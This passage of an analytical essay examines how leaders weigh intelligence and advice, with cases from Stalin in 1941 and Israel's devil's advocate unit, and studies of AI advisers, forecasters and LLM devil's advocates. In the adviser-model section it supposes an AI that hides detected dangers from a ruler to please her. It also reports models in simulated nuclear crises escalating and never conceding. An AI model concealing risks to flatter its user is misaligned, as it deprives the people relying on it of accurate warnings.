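Many earlier warnings had been wrong about the date. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, counts at least fourteen predicted dates or periods, starting with March 1941, and nearly all had passed by 21 June. The reports also conflicted. The ambassador in London still thought an attack unlikely. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, estimated that at most 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union, about as many as faced Britain. The true figure was 154, plus the divisions of Germany's allies.

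Germany could not hide its army in the east, so it spread false rumours that Hitler would soon demand concessions, such as a 99-year lease on Ukraine, and that the troops were there to frighten Stalin into agreeing. Many British officials believed the rumours too. Murphy's book also reprints two letters in which Hitler assured Stalin that the troops were there to escape British bombing. Steury notes that some people may doubt the letters are genuine.

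Stalin's own reasoning led him to the same conclusion. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, so he thought Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain. He also knew that Britain would benefit if Germany and the Soviet Union fought, so Churchill's warnings looked self-serving to him.

Probability theory shows why so many warnings could change his mind so little. The odds of an invasion after a report are

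odds before × (chance of the report if invasion is coming / chance of the report if it is a bluff)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Stalin put the chance of an invasion that summer at 20%. If reports of massing troops were 95% likely before an invasion and 90% likely during a bluff, they would raise his estimate only to 21%. Further reports of the same troops would add little, because a bluff would explain them too.

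Stalin needed evidence that a German bluff could not explain. By 21 June, Germany had still made no demands. If a blackmailer had an 80% chance of making demands by then, and an invader would make none, the lack of demands was five times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff. That should have raised Stalin's estimate of the chance of invasion from 20% to 56%. Even a 20% chance would normally have justified moving troops into position, but Stalin feared that doing so would give Hitler an excuse to attack.

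Historians disagree about how reasonable Stalin was. Gabriel Gorodetsky calls his policy "rational and level-headed". Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, objects that Stalin had executed many of his best foreign intelligence officers, was irrationally suspicious of Britain and was surrounded by people afraid to disagree with him. Steury concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. But Steury reports that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's views, and prospered. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941.

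Fear distorted some of the reports, but Stalin received enough accurate ones that the main failure was how he interpreted them. Vladimir Putin may have made the same mistake on a smaller scale in 2022, if he did refuse his intelligence chiefs' advice to delay the invasion of Ukraine.

### How leaders choose what to believe

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe. This is often sensible, since a leader who changed policy after every contrary report could not govern. The habit becomes dangerous when almost any report can be made to fit. If Stalin took a quiet border as a sign of peace and a crowded one as a sign of blackmail, he could not have learned from either that war was coming.

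Jervis later added a political reason. Leaders need confidence and support to carry out a policy, while intelligence agencies tend to raise doubts and complications. Doubts do more harm to a leader who has committed more to the policy.

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British and American leaders judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Intelligence agencies relied heavily on what they could count, such as weapons and troops. Leaders gave more weight to vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leader. After first meeting Hitler in 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him, correctly, that Soviet aims were changing. If Hitler's letters to Stalin are genuine, they were a personal signal of this kind, which Stalin had to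 weigh against counts of German divisions.

An AI that estimates an enemy's intentions from satellite images and troop movements would produce the kind of evidence that leaders in Yarhi-Milo's cases tended to discount, and better analysis alone would not stop leaders from discounting it.

### Experiments on power and advice

Power itself may make people listen less. Psychologists measure this by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. The weight they give the advice is

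*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight *w* is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it completely. When the person and the adviser are equally well informed, the best weight is usually about 0.5.

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time they had power over others, some about a time they lacked it, and some about their recent meals. All then saw an adviser's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate.

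These differences are modest. A leader who thinks he faces 120 divisions, and whose adviser says 200, would revise his estimate to 135 if he gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and to 142 if he gave it 0.28. Weighting the two estimates equally would give 160. In another experiment, where the quality of the advice varied, people who felt powerful made less accurate final estimates.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found much larger effects and tested whether expertise helps. Their table of results would look roughly like this for the share of judgments in which people ignored the advice completely:

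| Adviser | People who felt powerful | People who felt powerless |
|---|---|---|
| No practice at the task | 68% | 23% |
| Ten practice rounds with feedback | 76% | 9% |
| Average performer | 53% | 31% |
| Among the top 5% of performers | 56% | 7% |

In experiments by Tost and colleagues, people who felt powerless listened more to better advisers, but people who felt powerful did not. The researchers attribute this difference to the threat an expert poses to a powerful person's standing. In the third experiment, powerful participants felt more competitive than powerless ones when the adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average. In the fourth, making powerful participants feel cooperative towards their adviser led them to give expert advice more weight.

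In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation found research misconduct in four other papers. She denies committing misconduct. Until other researchers replicate this paper's larger effects, the smaller ones that See and colleagues found are a safer guide.

*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, warns that many participants in power experiments like these may have guessed what the researchers wanted and behaved accordingly. Writing about power for a few minutes is also very different from ruling a country for twenty years. Long rule could have a stronger effect, but confident people may also be more likely to gain power, in which case a ruler's resistance to advice would be both a cause and a result of his power.

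### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Whether people listen more to a machine than to a person seems to depend on what they have seen the machine do and whether they already have an opinion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person, which suggests that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

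*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found the opposite. In tasks such as predicting a song's popularity and estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph, people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. They had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

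In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people's preference for algorithms was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. A ruler is more like these professionals than like someone guessing a stranger's weight. He usually has an opinion already, and an AI that advised him for years would make errors he could remember. If an AI had predicted a German attack for March, April and May 1941, Stalin might have had little trust in it by June, when Germany did attack.

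Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A ruler might therefore accept an AI whose estimates he could edit. But if he edited only the estimates he disliked, he would keep his errors, and the edited estimates would appear to support them.

Unlike the algorithms in those studies, language models can argue for their advice. In a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin, Thomas Costello and colleagues, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held with a model that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert as when they knew it was an AI. The facts and arguments seem to have persuaded them, regardless of the supposed source. This is encouraging for an AI that has to contradict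 a ruler, but it doesn't suggest that people accept correction more easily from a machine than from a person.

Persuasion may also stop short of action, as it did in the 2026 experiment whose participants admired an AI's advice without acting on it.

### Too much trust in welcome answers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, appears to be the opposite problem. In *Computer says, “war”?*, the introduction to a research collection on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to contribute more directly to such decisions soon. They fear that leaders who see language models as almost human will mistake a prediction for a reasoned and even ethical judgement. Such leaders might also hand responsibility to the system, so that a president could blame it for a war he had chosen to start.

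*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research finding that people in high-stakes operations accept 60–80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably incorrect ones. That figure is for operators, so it is weak evidence of how a head of state with firm views and weeks to decide would respond. The paper's argument about habit is more relevant to rulers. Officers develop judgement by making decisions, so if they defer to AI throughout their careers, a ruler will have fewer people able to notice when the AI is wrong.

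Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI could hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The warning comes from an opinion article, not an experiment, but it suggests how the same ruler could trust a machine both too much and too little. He could accept its answer as objective when it agreed with him and remember its past errors when it did not.

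Evidence from government is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that found no general tendency to trust an algorithm over a human expert. In one experiment, people followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, but the experiment with civil servants did not repeat this result. The civil servants were tested after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

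A ruler who believed an AI only when it predicted success would be too confident on average, even if the AI were honest. Suppose half of his plans would succeed and the AI predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time. If he always believed it, he would be 80% confident in half of his plans and 20% confident in the rest, for an average of 50%, which matches his actual success rate. If he believed only its favourable predictions and otherwise stayed at 50%, his average confidence would be 65%. He might launch the same plans as before, but he would prepare less for failure.

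An AI adviser might also make a ruler's human advisers more deferential. On the evening of 21 June 1941, Stalin's generals assumed he had better information than they did. Advisers would find that assumption easier to make if a ruler could show them AI output that supported his view, especially if nobody else had seen how he phrased the question.

A Korean journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was in control of an AI assistant or merely endorsing its conclusions. Bryson (2026) replied in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that there is no simple way to monitor this, so powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account. In a personalist autocracy, the ruler has dismantled most of that network.

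### Losing face and switching off the machine

A ruler might lose less face when criticised by an AI than by a person. He can hear the criticism alone, before he has committed himself, and reverse his position without anyone knowing. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had a room full of officers to impress when Raad Hamdani warned a conference in 1995 that Iraq was falling behind the United States. An AI also has no faction that would gain if the ruler admitted a mistake. If Tost and colleagues are right that powerful people resist experts because they see them as rivals, a ruler might accept expert advice more easily from something he regards as his own tool. But nobody in their experiments received advice from a machine, and a ruler proud of his judgement might still compete with one.

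An AI's lack of personal stakes also makes its warning easier to dismiss. Proskurov risked his life by telling Stalin the truth, which was a sign that he believed it. An AI's warning carries no such sign because the AI risks nothing. Dismissing a respected general can also alarm the army, while ignoring an AI offends few people, if any.

A ruler can also keep rephrasing his question until he likes the answer. Suppose a model warns against an invasion 80% of the time, and each rewording produces an independent answer. After five attempts, the chance of at least one favourable answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. After ten, it is 89%. A ruler who remembered only the favourable answer could sincerely believe that the machine supported him. It would be harder to ask a general the same question ten times, because the general would notice what the ruler wanted and might give in.

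Which effect is stronger probably depends on how far the ruler has committed himself. On a question where he has no fixed view, such as how many troops an enemy can supply, experiments suggest that people often accept a machine's estimate, and in Anthropic's trial even experts did so on technical choices. Once he has staked his reputation on a policy, an AI can spare him an argument with a subordinate, but changing course would still damage his reputation. Mao accused Peng Dehuai of leading a clique against the party after Peng criticised the Great Leap Forward. He could not have accused a machine of that, but to act on its criticism he would still have had to abandon a campaign he had launched in front of the whole country.

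## Devil's advocates, human and artificial

Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward on his own initiative, which made it easier for Mao to treat the criticism as disloyalty. A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the prevailing view, which should make criticism safer to give but does not oblige anyone to listen. Israel has employed official devil's advocates for about fifty years.

### Israel's review unit

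On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen their armies massing, but its analysts were convinced that Egypt would not fight until it had better aircraft and missiles, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended removing the head of military intelligence and his chief analyst. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, the army also set up a devil's advocate unit on the commission's recommendation. The unit's Aramaic nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

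*Intelligence Supervision*, from INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv, reviews a 2023 history of the unit written with access to internal documents. The unit checks the work of the research division, which writes the army's intelligence assessments. It can argue the opposite of an assessment, propose an alternative or review the work as a colleague would. Its influence depends on persuasion, and according to the history it was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the head of the unit. The unit is far smaller than the research division and cannot read everything the analysts read. Constant objections also annoy the analysts, and the unit can then lose access to the discussions it needs to follow. Attempts to copy it in Israel's other main intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, were less successful.

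The unit can write directly to people at the top. Its head did so shortly before 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to all senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual strategy session on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the Palestinian Authority, its rival, was recovering and Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia.

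This account comes from a letter, reported by Israeli television, that the officer wrote in December, after the attack. He had reason to present his warnings favourably, although he gave dates that others could check. Even by his own account, he did not predict an invasion, so a minister who believed him might have expected rockets instead.

Other people had more specific evidence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a non-commissioned officer who sent her superiors three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which "Sergeant V", of the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

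The sergeant's evidence concerned what Hamas was preparing to do, while the devil's advocate had explained why it might act soon. Each would have strengthened the other, but the published summary of his argument does not mention the exercises. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army's inquiry found officers also explained away signs of Hamas activity that night, partly by attributing them to the group's general worries.

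The Cipher Brief concludes that Israel had no effective process for questioning assumptions. That is too harsh on the unit if its head's account is accurate. By that account, he questioned the main assumption in writing and sent the result to the right people, so the failure was mostly in how they read it. The problem may have outlasted the attack. Dozens of intelligence reservists later complained to Israel's State Comptroller that the army still stifled dissenting views, as Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports.

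### American attempts to organise dissent

The 1973 war surprised American intelligence too. Three days before it began, the CIA reported a Syrian officer's explanation that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. After the war, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, tried to build an "automatic challenge" into the agencies' work (Marchio 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*).

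Colby's staff interviewed intelligence managers and completed a proposal in November 1974. Most of the managers opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some thought the role would push whoever played it towards extreme positions, since everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers should do with an opposing view that the agencies had no reason to believe. The staff also noticed that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have any real effect. In 1975 a general on Colby's staff suggested appointing an advocate only for papers that were controversial, unusually important or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the idea.

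A better-known experiment followed in 1976, when teams of outside experts, known as Team B, competed with the intelligence agencies' own analysts to assess Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had pressed for the competition and helped choose the experts. The first two teams worked constructively with the agencies. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote what Marchio calls a "lengthy polemic" intended to discredit the analysts. Someone leaked it, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, used it in their campaign.

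Team B shows that organised dissent can serve a political purpose if people with a stake in the outcome choose the dissenters. The question they are asked also matters, since assessing a missile's accuracy left less room for politics than assessing the Soviet leadership's intentions.

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of a Red Cell to think unconventionally. Its papers were meant to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment. The Red Cell already existed in October 2002, when US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons without using their procedures for challenging assumptions.

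### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Results from laboratory studies are more favourable. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Some groups sought consensus, some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decision and more willing to keep working together. A ruler who values harmony might therefore prefer consensus, even though it leads to worse plans.

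It is less clear which form of conflict works better. Schweiger's team found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, a study of 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the opposite, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people decided better after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation, while results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent.

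The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether devil's advocates are as effective as people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the set-up of one experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people also favoured a low amount. A third argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical in both conditions. People who faced the role-player mostly thought of further support for their original view. In another experiment, published in 2001, sincere dissent led to better results than role-played dissent, judged by the number and quality of people's solutions.

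Nemeth suggests that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. Role-played dissent also conveys less information. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack. A sincere analyst would object to the official assessment 60% of the time if an attack were coming, but only 5% of the time if not. The analyst's objection therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 12 and raises the commander's estimate to 39%. A devil's advocate would object whether or not an attack was coming, so the objection leaves the estimate at 5% unless it contains evidence that changes the commander's mind. The head of the Israeli unit apparently believed his warning, but readers who knew his job had no easy way to know that he did.

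### Language models that object

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was the first major test of a language model as devil's advocate. In the experiment, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from a deliberately flawed prediction program. The language model, GPT-3.5, objected either to the program's prediction or to the majority's. It either asked a few questions at the start or argued throughout.

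Only the version that argued against the program throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations and barely passed the usual test of significance. With four versions tested, chance alone could produce at least one significant result nearly one time in five. Objecting to the majority, which is closer to what a ruler's critic would have to do, had no significant effect. When one of the objectors kept repeating itself, a participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest.

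*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. In the study, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so a group could be sure of the right answer only by pooling them. In some groups, a newer model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. The model did not know which candidate was best. With this help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without it.

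The experiment did not separate the effect of the objections from that of the summaries and prompts. The group members were also strangers who could earn a bonus by agreeing on the right answer and had no reason to hide what they knew. A general who knows his brigades are not ready may have a strong reason to stay quiet when a machine prompts him.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a ruler's council. They put 96 Koreans in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on how the seniors evaluated them. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe choice and juniors towards a bold one. In some discussions, a model regularly posted counterarguments it had generated. In others, the junior could also send objections privately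 to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Juniors were more satisfied when the model raised only its own counterarguments, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who disagreed. The private channel backfired, as juniors who had it rated their safety in speaking up at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 without AI. This was partly because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only about a dozen juniors used the private channel, and the tasks had no correct answer, so we cannot tell from the study whether anyone decided better.

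Models do not always keep to the role of critic either. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models drafted a constitution together, with one assigned to be an adversary. Two of the six model families could not sustain that role, and the adversary had no measurable effect on the result even where it worked as intended. *When Roles Fail* (2026) is more encouraging about criticism. Models told to defend a political statement often gave up when given a fact that contradicted it, but models told to attack one were more persistent.

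Giving one model several personalities is a poor substitute for independent advisers. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), researchers gave models value profiles based on surveys of real people. The models started out disagreeing more than people do, but their deliberation did not improve. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of research on debates between models, cites evidence that models with different personas may still reason alike unless they also use different methods.

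### A design for a ruler's office

These results suggest separating the job of objecting from that of forecasting. A ruler's office could use three models from different suppliers, each run by a different team. One would argue against a plan as strongly as it could. The other two would estimate, without taking a side, the chance that each of the plan's assumptions was true, one using the government's reports and the other using only outside sources. The office would fix the questions before anyone saw an answer and record every forecast with its date.

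The questions should cover a plan's assumptions as well as its goal. If Vladimir Putin's office had asked in February 2022 only whether Russian troops could take Kyiv, an honest model might have predicted that they could, as many Western officials did. But the planners also assumed that Ukraine could raise no more than 40,000 extra troops. Suppose they gave a 5% chance of Ukraine exceeding that number within a month and a model gave 70% (both figures are made up). The office could grade both forecasts with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

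| Forecaster | Forecast | Score if Ukraine exceeds 40,000 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Model | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

This score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.63 for saying 5% to please the ruler. It also punishes automatic pessimism. If half of all plans succeed, a forecaster who gives every plan a 10% chance of success will average 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A good record would therefore give the ruler a reason to take a gloomy forecast seriously, which he lacks when a devil's advocate objects to everything.

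But the record would take years to build. Suppose one forecaster calls 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 60%. After ten independent questions, the weaker forecaster would still have at least as many right answers as the stronger one about 22% of the time. Wars are rare, so most of the questions would have to be about smaller matters, such as harvests or foreign elections, and skill at those may not carry over to wars.

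Staff could weaken the system long before then. They could replace "more than 40,000 troops" with "serious resistance", which is too vague to score, or keep an awkward report from the model that relies on government sources. Colby's managers preferred the mildest form of challenge, and officials who fear their ruler would have more reason to. The ruler might also choose models that think as he does. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 976 managers, found that highly educated managers became more overconfident with AI help, especially from a like-minded system, while experienced managers did not.

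Even if the system worked perfectly, the ruler could ignore it, as Israel's leaders apparently ignored their devil's advocate. He could also use it as cover, citing its long list of objections to assure his generals that he had considered every risk, even if he hadn't read the list.

### Why an autocrat might keep it

Israel created its unit after a public failure, on the recommendation of a commission that could also call for the removal of intelligence chiefs. Nobody can impose such a unit on a personalist ruler, so it would last only as long as he found it useful.

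A ruler would find an AI devil's advocate most useful for testing other people's claims. If a defence minister promised that 90% of the army's vehicles would be working by spring, a model could forecast the real figure and an inspector could later count them. Saddam Hussein would have learned something about his son Qusay's reports from such a check, without having to admit a mistake himself. A ruler might therefore keep the system for years but forbid questions about his own plans, even though he needs it most for those.

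He might allow those questions too if the criticism stayed private, because a model cannot attract followers as a human critic can. The danger would be that its records leaked. The Israeli officer's letter about his ignored warnings reached a television channel within months of the attack. A leaked forecast showing that a dictator had known his war would probably fail could be as useful to a rival as a speech by a dissenting general. The dictator could destroy the forecasts, but then he could not check which of his advisers had been right.

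Keeping the criticism private would also stop it from encouraging others to disagree. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a single challenge to a unanimous group frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. Some juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment felt less alone when the AI objected in front of everyone. If a ruler reads a model's objections by himself, his generals will not know about them, and those who doubt the plan will have no more reason to speak than before.

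## Whether far more capable AI advisers would end the disadvantage

A ruler would have less need for generals who dare to speak up if an AI understood the war better than any of them. Davidson and colleagues expect future AI to surpass the best human experts at strategic planning and to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. An autocrat with such an adviser might escape the competence penalty altogether.

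### Expert advice without an able rival

Hannah Arendt, whom Gunitsky quotes, wrote that dictators appoint "crackpots and fools" for their loyalty. An AI could give a ruler expert analysis without trying to take power or win a post under whoever replaces him, so he would no longer need such people. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more".

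On one view, autocrats are badly advised only because their advisers are human, so a very capable AI could also help at the other stages of advice. It could read every unit's records instead of a summary, and compare them with satellite images and foreign news. It could give the ruler an opinion of a minister that wasn't softened by fear of the minister's revenge. If its forecasts kept coming true, even a ruler as sure of himself as Saddam Hussein might start to listen to it.

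### The adviser example with an AI

The earlier example of adviser choice used made-up numbers, not Egorov and Sonin's. In it, a challenged ruler had a 14.3% chance of falling with a mediocre adviser (competence 0.6) and a 15.6% chance with an able one (0.9), because the able adviser was more often worth bribing. With an AI of competence 0.9 that nobody can reward for betrayal, her chance of falling drops to 3%, because she is vulnerable 30% of the time and the AI misses the danger in a tenth of those cases.

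The AI might still hide dangers because its training taught it to please. Let *s* be the share of cases in which it detects danger but assures the ruler that all is well. Her chance of falling is then

0.27*s* + 0.03

| Adviser | Chance of falling | Needless caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre human (0.6) | 14.3% | 24.4% |
| Able human (0.9) | 15.6% | 3.7% |
| AI (0.9), *s* = 0 | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| AI (0.9), *s* = 20% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
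| AI (0.9), *s* = 42% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| AI (0.9), *s* = 60% | 19.2% | 2.8% |

Once *s* exceeds about 42%, the ruler would be safer with the mediocre human. Making the AI more capable barely raises this threshold. Even an AI that detected every danger would lose its advantage at about 48%.

Nobody has measured *s* for a ruler. Greater knowledge alone may not reduce it to zero, because in Egorov and Sonin's model the AI already has more information than its user and still gives biased advice.

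The ruler's chance of falling also doesn't account for the harm from needless caution. Acting on a false alarm harms her, for example when she makes a concession she did not have to make. An honest AI causes almost twice as much needless caution as the able human, because the human conceals some false alarms along with the real ones. The AI still causes far less of it than the mediocre human.

The example also assumes that the ruler heeds every warning, that nobody bribes the engineers and that the AI's information is as good as a human adviser's. If frightened officials keep 30% of the detectable dangers out of the records, and the AI wrongly reassures her about a fifth of the rest, her chance of falling is 14.9%. That is slightly higher than with a mediocre human adviser who hears about the hidden dangers from his own contacts. A human who relied on the same records would also do worse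 than one with such contacts.

### How well AI forecasts

Most of the evidence on AI's strategic judgement comes from forecasting, where AI has improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters compete with AI programs that search the news and consult language models. Both sides give probabilities on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A score of zero means the ten best programs, as a team, matched the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

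Other tests have had similar results. In 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems performed statistically indistinguishably from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment.

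AI has also done well at business judgement. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answer. The best model put 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model alone.

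Some test questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and an AI can score well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in doubting their rivals. But a forum post by Dominus (2026) reached a similar conclusion, finding that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price. An AI advising a ruler on a secret invasion would have no such price to copy, because no market would reflect his plan.

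A ruler also needs to know what will happen *if* he invades. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Countries that mobilise may be more likely to be attacked because they mobilise when they see an attack coming, so a ruler who asks what usually follows mobilisation could wrongly conclude that it provokes attacks.

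The quality of a model's advice also depends on the subject. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the first days of the 2026 Middle East war, which began after their training ended. At 11 points, the researchers gave the models only the news available at that moment and asked what would happen next. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many governments, and at first they predicted that the fighting would stay contained. In 2022, a model with the same strengths might have advised Vladimir Putin well on fuel and railways but less well on whether Ukrainians would fight.

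### Advice in simulated wars and crises

There is less evidence on how well AI recommends a course of action. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy or on a close substitute such as a strategy game. They argue that AI is hard to test on foreign policy because governments have almost unlimited options, hide their intentions and disagree about what counts as success.

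Strategies are easier to judge in games with fixed rules than in war. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, the AI program Diplodocus found strategies that experienced players usually avoid. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval one, and it gave up areas that people considered vital so that it could take others that were easier to defend. A professional player adopted some of its ideas. A very capable adviser might also suggest options that no general would think of, but a ruler could not replay the war to find out whether they were brilliant or mistaken.

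In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose its own from a list of options scored up to 1,000 points, the score for all-out nuclear war. In crises without a deadline, the predictions were fairly accurate, with average errors of 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash.

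The models could be badly wrong when a game had a deadline. Claude was winning one game with a turn left when it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Saddam had drawn a similar conclusion about the United States from its mild response to the attack on the USS *Stark*.

Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. An adviser that never recommended concessions would have served Saddam poorly in the autumn of 1990, when he most needed someone to recommend leaving Kuwait. Newer models may behave differently, and these models were playing leaders rather than advising them.

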